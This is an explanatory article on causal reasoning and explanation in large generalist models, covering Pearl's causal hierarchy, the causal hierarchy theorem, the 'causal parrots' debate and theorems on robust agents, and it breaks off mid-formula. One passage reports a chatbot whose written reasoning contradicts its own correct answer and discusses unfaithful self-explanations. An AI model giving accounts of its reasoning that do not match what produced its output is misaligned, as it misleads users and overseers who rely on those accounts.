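# Explanation and causal reasoning in large generalist neural models

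## Causes, explanations and generalist models

A generalist model is a single neural network trained on many kinds of data and used for many tasks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are the best-known kind. Multimodal models take in images or sound as well as text. These networks get most of their abilities from training to predict the next piece of data from the pieces before it. Prediction requires only information about which things tend to occur together. Researchers disagree about whether it also teaches a network what causes what, and whether anyone can correctly explain what caused a network to produce a particular output. Both disputes draw on ideas that predate these networks, mostly from statistics and the philosophy of science.

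### Training by prediction, then by reward

Gato, from the company DeepMind, is an early example of a generalist model. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one network with 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. They converted all the data into one flat sequence of tokens, short units that are mostly integers. Text becomes word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, an image becomes a row of square patches, and a button press or the torque on a robot's joint becomes a number from a fixed range.

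The network takes in the sequence so far and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training then nudges the parameters so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Written out for one sequence, training minimises

$$-\sum_{l} m_l \log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

where $s_l$ is the token at position $l$, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $m_l$ is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. The $m_l$ is easy to skip over, but it matters here. Gato receives camera images and joint readings, yet its training never scores it on predicting them. It learned which action an expert took next, and nothing in the loss rewarded a correct forecast of what that action would do. For the simulated tasks the experts were other programs, each a specialist. On over 450 of the 604 tasks Gato scored more than halfway from a random policy to the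 relevant expert, though the specialists behind the Atari data still beat it.

Researchers have begun to build such agents from existing multimodal models because, according to *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025), training one from scratch takes a lot of computation. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes converting one of these models into an agent for robot manipulation, navigation, video games and on-screen interfaces. Training it to imitate demonstrations produced a capable agent, but it handled mistakes badly and its data had too little variety. The full method, as *OmniActor* (2025) summarises it, also includes online reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a score, and is trained to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers of today's language models follow the same order. They first train the model at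 length to predict the next token, then use reinforcement learning on tasks that have a score, such as a person's rating or a program's check of a maths answer.

During prediction, the next page of text is the same whatever the network outputs. During reinforcement learning, the model's outputs can change what it receives next. This difference bears on causation because the model is then running something like small experiments, at least inside the environments that its developers provide. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists the consequences of actions among the things that a generalist agent should learn in reusable form, but this is a goal and not a report that any agent has reached it.

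### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

Asking whether a network has learned causes requires a way to write causes down. The usual way is a structural causal model, a set of variables in which a function computes each variable's value from its direct causes and a random term. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) defines it formally as $\langle U, V, F, P(U) \rangle$, where $U$ is the set of background influences that the model leaves unexplained, $V$ is the set of variables that it explains, $F$ is the set of functions, and $P(U)$ is the probability distribution of $U$. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph.

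The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, with no randomness in it:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level, the flame and the meat take values from 0 to 3, and the other variables are 0 or 1. If someone connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the meat comes out at 3, which means well done.

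An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. The model represents this by replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged. If someone forces the flame to low, do(Flame = 1), regardless of the gas level, the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because changing an effect does not change its causes. By contrast, someone who only *saw* a low flame, with the igniter pressed, would rightly conclude that the gas was low.

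This model has two properties that often come up in arguments about neural networks. First, its symbols have explicit semantics. "Gas knob = 2" means medium wherever it appears, and anyone can state that meaning. Second, each equation is a module, a part that does one identifiable job and that an engineer can change or reuse without disturbing the rest. An engineer who fits a different burner, for example, needs to rewrite only the equation for Flame. Nobody writes the internals of a trained network this way, and whether something similar forms there during training is an empirical question.

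Judea Pearl, the computer scientist most closely associated with this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association, $P(y \mid x)$, is about what seeing one thing indicates about another, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. Intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$, is about the effects of acting, as in "If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?" Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, as in "I took the aspirin and my headache stopped, but was it the aspirin?" Pearl writes this as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ had X been $x$, given that X was in fact $x'$ and the outcome $y'$. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's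 Causal Hierarchy* (2026) adds that questions about interventions typically concern the future, while counterfactual questions concern the past.

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about association and intervention. Pearl claims that data alone cannot take anyone from the lower kinds of question to the higher ones, and the causal hierarchy theorem makes this exact. A shop cannot learn from its sales records alone what will happen if it doubles a price, because earlier price rises happened under other circumstances. A drug trial measures the drug's average effect, but no one can rerun it on the same treated patients without the drug to see how they would have fared.

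Gendron and colleagues classify machine learning methods by the same scheme. They place supervised and unsupervised learning at association, and say reinforcement learning can reach intervention because it interacts with its environment. A similar table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places multi-armed bandits, programs that learn by trying options and observing the rewards, at intervention, and lists no machine learning method for counterfactuals.

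### The treatment that looks harmful

A numerical example makes the gap between seeing and doing easier to believe. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form, and doctors mostly treat the severe cases.

| | Share of patients | Share treated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

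Treatment adds 0.1 to the chance of recovery in both groups. Now pool the records. Half of all patients get the treatment, and 80% of those are severe cases. Among the untreated the proportions are the other way round. So

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{treated}) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{untreated}) = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.72$$

Treated patients do worse by 14 percentage points. The records and arithmetic are correct, and the gap arises because the treated group contains far more people who were likely to do badly anyway. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome.

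To find out what the treatment does, one has to weight the groups by their share of *all* patients instead of their share of the treated. Pearl gives the formula for a graph of this shape, $P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z)$, where $z$ runs over the values of the confounder:

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{treat})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{not treat})) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.60$$

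The treatment helps after all, and a large trial that assigned it by coin flip would find about the same figures, because treatment would not depend on severity. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives a real example from early Covid-19 data, in which the fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall but higher in China within every age group.

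The formula gives the right answer only if the arrows in the graph are right, and the table does not show the arrows. Suppose staff had recorded severity a week after treatment began, and the treatment itself had turned mild cases severe. All the numbers above could be the same. But severity would then be part of how the treatment works, so adjusting for it would be a mistake, and the raw comparison of 0.58 with 0.72 would give the true effect, provided treatment and outcome had no common cause. Pearl says the confounder graph's assumptions have no testable implications, so the data can neither support nor refute them.

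Counterfactual questions require still more information. In the original story, we might ask whether a severe patient who recovered with the treatment would have recovered without it. The recovery rates of 0.5 with treatment and 0.4 without it are not enough to answer this. If one hidden trait, such as general robustness, determines recovery in both cases, then the most robust 40% recover regardless and the treatment lets the next 10% recover, so the probability is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If recovery with the treatment is independent of recovery without it, the probability is 0.4. Both assumptions predict identical results in a randomised trial. Someone who has the functions of the full causal model can calculate the answer in three steps, which Gendron and colleagues list as abduction (inferring the hidden factors from what happened), action (making the change) and prediction (computing the new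 outcome).

A network trained to forecast recovery from this hospital's records, without the severity column, would learn that treatment goes with poor outcomes. Its forecasts would be right on average as long as the doctors kept assigning treatment the same way. If the hospital began assigning treatment by coin flip, treated patients would recover at a rate of 0.70, but the network would still forecast 0.58. The link between treatment and poor outcomes is a spurious correlation, which is a statistical connection between a cue and an outcome that does not come from the cue causing the outcome, and that can break when conditions change. The treatment does affect recovery here, but the *negative* link comes from severity. The encyclopedia gives a purer example, in which people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with a headache because of how much they drank the night before. A shortcut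 is a rule a model has learned that relies on a spurious correlation.

*Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)* (Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf, 2025) points out that once a model relies on a spurious cue, that cue is a cause of the model's output. For example, sleeping in one's clothes may well cause a model to predict a headache, even though it does not cause headaches.

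### What counts as an explanation

Of the several philosophical accounts of causal explanation, James Woodward's interventionist account fits experiments on networks most naturally. Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation must answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions, which ask how the outcome would change if the conditions cited in the explanation changed. Showing that the outcome was to be expected is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. The pills make the outcome expected but don't explain it, because he would not get pregnant if he stopped taking them either.

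Explanations of this kind are better when the generalisation behind them holds under more changes. Hooke's law gives a spring's force correctly until someone stretches the spring too far, while the law of gravitation holds over a much wider range. The hospital's raw correlation fails as soon as anyone intervenes on treatment.

One important objection for neural networks is that if explanations improve with the number of what-if questions they answer, the most detailed description is always the best explanation. For a network, that would be the complete list of its parameters, from which a computer can work out the effect of any change to the input. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, consider such a complete mathematical description useless as an explanation of what a network does in a specific context. They also criticise the remark that a model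 is only predicting the next token, because it redescribes the behaviour without revealing the mechanism behind it. They ask for interventions, in Woodward's sense, on particular parts inside the network to see what each contributes. That seems right, but it means a good explanation of a model must both hold up under intervention and be short enough for a person to use, and the what-if criterion covers only the first requirement.

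Language models pose a difficulty that grills and springs do not, because they produce fluent reasons for their own outputs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish the different virtues of an explanation and to be especially clear about faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the reader. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet in practice. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) applies the distinction to self-explanations, which are a model's own accounts of why it gave an output. People find these accounts convincing, but their accuracy is much harder to check because nobody has the true explanation to compare them with.

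Leeb and colleagues give an example in which a chatbot's written reasoning contradicts its correct answer. A racketeer sets out at 4:30 p.m. to collect $10,000 at about $800 a stop, needs ten minutes between stops, and wants to eat before seven. He can, because thirteen stops take a little over two hours. The chatbot also answered yes, but in its text it estimated that the job would take 200 minutes, which would have him finishing at 7:50. A test that checked only the answer would have counted this as a success. It is unclear from the transcript alone whether the text contributed to the "yes".

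Researchers disagree about how much to expect of models' self-explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models produce them by the same process as their predictions, without access to information about that process, so they are unlikely to be real introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's self-explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. The explanations helped in every case, and for the best-performing models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This test is close to Woodward's criterion. An explanation that passes the test carries real information about the model, but may not name the internal cause.

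### Reasoning about the world and explaining the model

Whether a model reasons correctly about causes in the world is a separate question from whether its explanation gives the true causes of its own output. In the hospital example, suppose a program adjusts for severity, finds recovery rates of 0.70 with treatment and 0.60 without, and recommends the treatment. When a doctor asks for the reason, it prints that treated patients in the records recovered more often. That is false of both the records and the program's own calculation, so its causal reasoning is sound but its self-explanation is unfaithful. A cruder program compares the raw rates, 0.58 with treatment and 0.72 without, advises against the treatment, and gives that comparison as its reason. Its explanation is faithful, but following its advice would mean ten fewer recoveries per hundred patients. A good score on causal puzzles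 is therefore no evidence that a model's stated reasons are true, and a faithful explanation may describe a shortcut rather than sound causal reasoning.

Researchers hold roughly four views on these questions. Pearl holds that models cannot learn causation from prediction, and *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends this view to nearly all current language models, attributing any causal reasoning they seem to show to regularities in their training data. The opposite view is that models do learn causation with enough scale. It resembles the hypothesis by Reed and colleagues that more data, computing power and parameters would yield an agent for any task, although they framed theirs as a claim about capability. A third group, including Millière and Buckner, holds that researchers can recover explanations from a trained network by intervening on its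 parts. Others think that developers must build explanation in from the start, as *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tries to do by making a model's predictions pass through named concepts with a causal structure.

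## The case that prediction alone does not teach causation

People who doubt that prediction teaches causation start from the fact that two different causal models can produce the same data with the same probabilities. A network trained to predict gets the same score for matching either model, so the score does not favour the true one. More data of the same kind cannot help, because the two models agree on all of it, and adding parameters cannot help either. A simple example with a few coin flips is enough to prove this.

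### Same observations, different effects of acting

X and Y are variables that can each be 0 or 1, and U is a hidden fair coin. In model A, U sets X, and Y copies X. In model B, U sets both X and Y.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | X = U, Y = X | X = U, Y = U |
| What an observer sees | both 0 half the time, both 1 half the time | the same |
| $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ | 1 | 0.5 |

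Suppose Y copies X in model A, while X and Y both copy the same fair coin in model B. Model A could describe a switch and the lamp it controls, and model B two lamps on one timer. If someone intervenes to set X to 1, written do(X = 1), Y is always 1 in model A but is 1 only half the time in model B. A network trained on a year of observations of either pair would learn to predict Y from X without error, but would have no evidence about what happens when someone intervenes to turn X on.

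The construction behind model B works for any table of data. A hidden random draw picks one row of the table, and that row sets all the variables at once. This model reproduces the data exactly even though none of the table's variables affects another, so a correlation alone never proves an effect.

The absence of a correlation doesn't rule out a causal effect. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a model in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, but treating everyone would raise recovery to three quarters. The increase comes from the quarter of patients who would respond to the treatment but never get it.

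### Same experiments, different answers about one patient

Experiments would distinguish model A from model B, but they cannot distinguish the next two models. Let X be a treatment that a trial assigns by coin flip, let Y be recovery, and let U be a second fair coin flip, independent of X, that represents a hidden factor in the patient.

- Model C: Y = U
- Model D: Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1

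In both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time. Setting X to 0 or 1 leaves the probability that Y is 1 at 0.5 in both models, because reversing a fair coin leaves it fair. Setting Y does not affect X in either model. Therefore, no observation or experiment on these two variables can distinguish the models.

The two models disagree about whether a patient who took the treatment and recovered (X = 1, Y = 1) would have recovered without it. In model C, Y = 1 means that U = 1, and Y is still 1 when X is changed to 0, so the patient would certainly have recovered. In model D, 1 = 1 xor U means that U = 0, and changing X to 0 gives Y = 0 xor 0 = 0, so the patient would certainly not have recovered. The treatment does nothing in model C. In model D it cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering, so a trial of any size would show no average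 effect.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved in the causal hierarchy theorem that such pairs exist for almost every structural causal model. For almost any given model, no higher level *collapses* to a lower one, meaning that some other model agrees with it on all questions at the lower level but disagrees on at least one question at the higher level.

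"Almost" here means that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them. Observation and intervention never collapse into each other, and the proof relies on constructions like the deck of cards. Intervention and counterfactuals do collapse in a few models, including model A, where no question about individual cases remains open once experiments show that Y always takes whatever value X is given. For typical models, Bareinboim and colleagues take two settings of the hidden factors that lead to different responses and swap those responses with some small probability. This changes the answers about what would have happened to whom without changing any of the experimental averages. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a similar result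 with a different notion of "almost". They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, which is the topological term for a negligibly thin set.

Answering a question at one level therefore takes knowledge from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues show what can go wrong when this is ignored, using an invented drug. In their population, about 44% of all patients survive under doctors' current prescribing, including 74% of those treated and 32% of those untreated. Survival would fall to 25% if everyone took the drug and to 40% if no one did. The drug helps only people with a natural resistance to the disease, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant people have. A hospital that read the correlation as an effect and treated everyone would lower survival by about 19 percentage points.

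The theorem's assumptions about the variables are modest. The list of variables is fixed and finite, each has finitely many values, and none causes itself through a loop. Hidden common causes may link them in any way. The rival models all share the same observed variables, and the questions are about those variables.

The more important assumption is that the learner knows the probabilities at one level perfectly, as if from an unlimited sample, and knows nothing else. It has no causal graph and no reason to think one model more likely than another. Settling a question then means ruling out every rival model, however contrived.

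Relaxing that last condition changes the result. Given a correct graph, the adjustment formula from the hospital example calculates an effect from plain records. Even a general assumption can be enough to recover part of the graph. For example, if we assume a relation is a straight line plus noise that does not follow a bell curve, an algorithm can work out from measurements alone that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. For this reason, Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. A neural network's architecture and the way it searches during training also favor some of the functions that fit its data over others, which amounts to making assumptions. The theorem shows that the data alone would not guarantee the network's answer, but not whether these assumptions are good or how often a network that follows them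 would be right.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The difference between observing an action and taking one causes a fault in agents that learn by imitation, as Gato did. The people or programs that supply the demonstrations often have information that the record leaves out, so their actions are evidence of that information. The agent's own actions provide no such evidence, but a network that adds its output to the sequence and then predicts the next item will treat them as if they did.

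The hospital from the previous section shows how this goes wrong. Its doctors could see how severe a case was, and 80% of the patients they treated were severe cases, against half of all patients. Suppose an agent learns from the records without the severity column. It meets a new patient, chooses "treat", and adds that choice to the sequence. It will now put the chance of a severe case at 80%, although the true chance is still 50%, because its choice had nothing to do with severity. A blood test that is right 70% of the time comes back "mild". The chance of a severe case should fall to 30%, but the agent arrives at

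$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

and goes on managing the patient as a severe case. Its own earlier choice has outweighed the test.

More records would only bring the agent's estimate closer to 0.8, which is the correct figure for patients whom doctors chose to treat. They would not correct the error, which comes from applying an accurate prediction to a case where the agent made the choice. A language model could make a similar mistake. People who state a fact confidently usually have some grounds for it, so a model trained on their writing may treat its own confident sentence as evidence that the fact is true, and base later statements on it.

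This error arises only when the demonstrator has information that the agent lacks. An agent that saw everything the doctors saw would not infer anything false about severity from its own choice of treatment, because it would already know the severity. A pure predictor could also learn both the 80% and the 50% from records that marked who chose each treatment and included some choices made by coin flip. An agent that trains on the results of its own actions will learn that those actions are not correlated with severity. The argument is therefore strongest against an agent trained only by imitation.

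When Mackenzie asked Pearl in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023) whether reinforcement learning lets a machine reach the level of intervention, Pearl placed it at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn by playing that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. According to Pearl, it cannot infer anything from this about a third move it has not tried, or about the effect of taking two actions together. His point about combinations is sound. Two drugs that each help when taken alone may be dangerous together, and separate trials would not reveal this. His point about untried moves seems too strong, because a chess network does score positions that were not in its training data, based on their similarity to ones that were, although that similarity does not guarantee an accurate score.

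### Causal parrots

For a language model, the observed variables are the tokens of its training text. The theorem implies that the probabilities of all texts do not determine what would follow if someone intervened in the writing, for example by changing a word in an author's half-finished draft. But users mostly ask about other things, such as drugs and prices. A sentence that reports the result of a drug trial is an observation of tokens, but it states the effect of an intervention on patients. The theorem applies when the data and the questions concern the same variables, whereas here the data are tokens and most of the questions are about the things the text describes.

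Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the theorem and describe it using their concept of a meta structural causal model. One causal model is *meta* with respect to another if observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second.

Their example starts from a published correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. In the lower model, wealth, chocolate and laureates each involve a fair coin:

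- High chocolate consumption: $X = E_3 \wedge E_1$
- Many laureates: $Y = E_3 \wedge E_2$

Here $E_3$ is wealth, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are independent influences, and $\wedge$ means that both must be 1. A quarter of all countries have many laureates, but the share is half among countries with high chocolate consumption, because those countries are all rich. Making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter, but data on chocolate and laureates alone cannot establish this.

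The meta model has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of the lower model, written as a grid of zeros and ones. Anyone who observes W can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates and conclude that $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = P(Y=1) = 1/4$. Observing W is therefore enough to answer a question about intervention. Similarly, someone who reads in an encyclopedia that temperature falls with altitude learns the direction of causation from measurements and inferences that somebody else made.

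Zečević and colleagues then conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised training error. They call such a model a "causal parrot". On their account, it can state that altitude affects temperature, but it could not have discovered this from thermometer readings, and it does not *understand* it in the sense they care about. This would explain why language models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong on similar questions, since such a model would also repeat false claims in its training data.

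The meta model explains precisely how a pure predictor can give correct causal answers without contradicting the theorem.

 

The word "only" in the conjecture is harder to support. Zečević and colleagues say that proving it would take three steps: identifying the meta model behind the training text, showing that the causal facts are the best answers in terms of training error, and showing that language models do give those facts as answers. They consider the first two close to infeasible and test the third. But a model that could derive causal facts would also give them as answers, so success at the third step does not show whether a model is reciting or reasoning. They also attribute the failures of older models to poor recall, and when GPT-4 did much better on some questions, they suggested that it might have trained on an earlier version of their paper. They label this as speculation,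 and it may be true, but if the conjecture can explain both failure and success, it needs a stricter test.

The formal argument also does not establish that language models "cannot be causal", because text contains methods as well as facts. Statistics textbooks print the adjustment formula next to worked examples, and the definition of a meta model does not limit W to one graph at a time. A network that had learned the formula as a procedure could apply it to a hospital that nobody has written about. Neither the theorem nor the meta model shows whether training on text produces such procedures or only a large stock of remembered answers.

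### Pearl's later view

Pearl's position has shifted. Pearl (2018) described seven tasks as beyond the reach of systems that learn only associations. His first verdict on large models, which Zečević and colleagues quote from social media, was harsher: "These models are castles in the air." In 2023 he told Mackenzie that he had needed to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training data that itself contains causal information. He said the restrictions between levels no longer hold for such data, since text may carry information about interventions and counterfactuals.

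Pearl still denies that ChatGPT has a causal model of its own. His favourite test is a story about a firing squad. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. ChatGPT has to say whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. The correct answer is no, because the death implies that the captain signalled, so the second rifleman would have fired anyway. ChatGPT first remarked on the danger of shooting people. After repeated prompting, it gave an answer that Pearl graded A+, which included the term "overdetermination" for an effect with more than one sufficient cause. But he expected to have to start the prompting over with a story about inoculations that had the same causal structure.

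In a later conversation with the machine learning engineer Alex Molak, *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, Pearl distinguished copying a causal model from learning one. The people who wrote the training text had models of the world, and a network can copy those models without learning one from data. He thinks that when no written model matches the question, the network mixes pieces of many models into a "salad" of associations. He said he did not know how the salad works and that researchers would have to experiment on it as a black box.

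Pearl's newer claim is more modest than the one he made in 2018. He predicts that language models will not carry a causal structure from one story to another. The 2018 claim was supported by the causal hierarchy theorem, while this prediction rests on his conversations with early versions of ChatGPT. The firing squad story is a poor test of the prediction because the story and its solution appear in *The Book of Why*, his popular book with Mackenzie, so a model could answer correctly by quoting it. The inoculation story is a better test. If a model solved new stories with the same causal structure but unfamiliar details, without coaching, the prediction would be wrong regardless of the theorem's result about coins.

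## The case that large models learn causal structure

Language models learn passively, but much of their training text describes people acting on the world and reporting the results. Medical journals publish randomised trials, engineers explain why a bridge failed, and historians argue about what would have happened if a general had waited a day. Researchers who think large models learn causal structure often start from this fact. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to someone reading a scientific paper, who sees the results of a real experiment without having carried it out.

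Even a post on a programming forum can contain a lot of causal information. A programmer might write that she changed one line and the program still crashed, then changed another and it ran, and explain that the second line had been dividing by zero. Because the post reports interventions and their results, the causal hierarchy theorem does not prevent a network from learning the cause of the crash from it.

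Pearl's 2018 argument was about systems that make no reference to the world outside their data. Lampinen and colleagues reply that the explanations people write may supply that reference.

However, the text that models are trained on describes causes more often than it describes the absence of a cause. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, describe an evaluation in which GPT models often produced false claims that one event had caused another. They suggest that this may be because writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but rarely mention that two events were unrelated.

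Zečević and colleagues accept that text contains causal facts, but they think language models can only repeat them. Testing this requires a learner to find a causal link that is missing from the training data.

### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen and colleagues built a test like this in a simulated system with five variables, A to E. Each episode had a new causal graph, with new arrow strengths and noise levels. The agent had five turns to set a variable to 4 or −4 and see what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and its reward depended on the value E reached.

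During training, the agent learned to predict an expert program's actions without acting itself. The expert intervened on each variable in turn, inferred the graph from the results and chose the best action for the goal. The training data included 1,277 graph structures. D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlated. The rule "never use D to raise E" would therefore have been consistent with everything the expert did.

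The researchers then tested the agent on graphs in which the strongest influence on E came through D. In the hardest version, D itself was the best variable to set. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward.

Cruder strategies can also earn rewards in this task, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four of them. One repeats the intervention that gave E its highest value during the five turns. Another finds the intervention that changed E the most and reverses its sign if E went down. The other two use only correlations, one controlling for the other variables and one not. The agent's actions matched the optimal ones significantly better than they matched any of these strategies.

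This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent still had to intervene to learn about each new graph. When the researchers let it only watch the variables, it did much worse. It had passively learned a procedure for running experiments and using their results. The task also avoided the hospital agent's problem of mistaking its own choice for evidence, because the expert based its choices on experimental results that the learner could also see.

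The agent handled the new link less well when trained on 428 graph structures instead of 1,277, and poorly when trained on 195. This is some evidence that scale helps, although it concerns the variety of the training data, not the size of the network. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen the expert test.

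The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. In their game, Chinchilla could change an object's colour, shape or texture and then learn whether choosing that object earned a reward. It had to work out which of the three properties determined the reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the properties ever did so, and the test used the third. Chinchilla succeeded, but only when the examples included written explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

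Chinchilla's success also depended on what the examples showed. It did far worse when the new property was texture if the expert in the examples stopped experimenting once it had found the right property. None of those examples showed the expert trying texture. The researchers had also picked the best of ten prompts for each condition, using scores on the two familiar properties.

These experiments contradict the claim that a passive learner can only repeat causal links from its training data. However, the graphs were small and had no loops. The agent's inputs and actions also fitted the task exactly, whereas a scientist usually has to decide which variables exist before testing any of them.

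### Why a robust agent needs a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The result holds for any agent design and training method.

The agent sees some of the variables in its environment, makes one decision and receives a score, called its utility. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best achievable. The environment changes through *local interventions*, each of which alters a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. In a mixture, the intervention is chosen at random. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies, but it cannot retrain.

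The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including variables that the agent cannot see.
- The agent's decision affects its utility directly, and not by changing other variables that affect the utility.
- No single policy is best for every possible version of the environment.

If $\pi_\sigma$ is the agent's policy under the change $\sigma$, and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy, the first condition is

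$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

For almost all such tasks, someone who knows the utility function and sees only the agent's policies can then reconstruct a causal model that satisfies

$$|P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

Here $P$ is the true probability that a variable has the value $v_i$ when its direct causes have the values $pa_i$, and $P'$ is the reconstructed one. The bound $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when the regret is zero and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. An agent with no regret reveals the full graph of everything that influences its utility. If the agent has some regret, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

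The idea of the proof is to find the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is lit, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Forcing the switch on lights the lamp with probability $p = 0.75$, but an outside observer does not know this number. With probability $q$, someone forces the switch on and leaves the lamp alone. Otherwise, they force the switch on and the lamp off. The lamp is then lit with probability $qp$, so a perfect agent bets on "lit" only when $qp$ is above one half. As $q$ rises, its bet changes at $q = 2/3$, which lets the observer calculate

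$$p = \frac{1}{2q} = \frac{1}{2 \times 2/3} = 0.75$$

The observer can then find the corresponding probability with the switch forced off. If the two probabilities differ, the switch affects the lamp.

An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might change its bet slightly too early or too late, so the observer's estimate of $p$ could be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.79. Halving the regret would roughly halve this range. The full proof applies the same idea along each chain of causes, starting with the variables that affect the utility directly and working back.

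Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these changes. This suggests how broad training could teach causation. An agent that trains in many environments gets more reward if it copes with changes, and it must learn a causal model to cope with enough of them. It could then use the same model for other decisions in the same environment.

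The theorem does not settle whether any current system has learned such a causal model. Nobody knows whether today's language models have low regret over the wide range of changes the theorem assumes, and benchmarks test only a few of those changes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, but less than the full causal model.

The result can also support doubts that prediction teaches causation. If neither a network's training data nor anything else determines whether X causes Y or Y causes X, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these changes. Richens and Everitt say that a simple reward signal may not be enough to teach an agent a causal model.

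"Learned" here also means only that the agent's policies contain enough information for someone to reconstruct the causal model. An enormous table listing the right decision for every change would qualify, although nothing in it would look like a causal graph. For evidence about what networks contain, Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

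### From new conditions to new goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that can achieve many different goals. In this setting, the agent sees the entire state of its environment, and its actions change that state. A world model consists of the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Goals can be sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, and the agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Someone who can query the agent's policy can then extract a world model in which the error of each probability is at most

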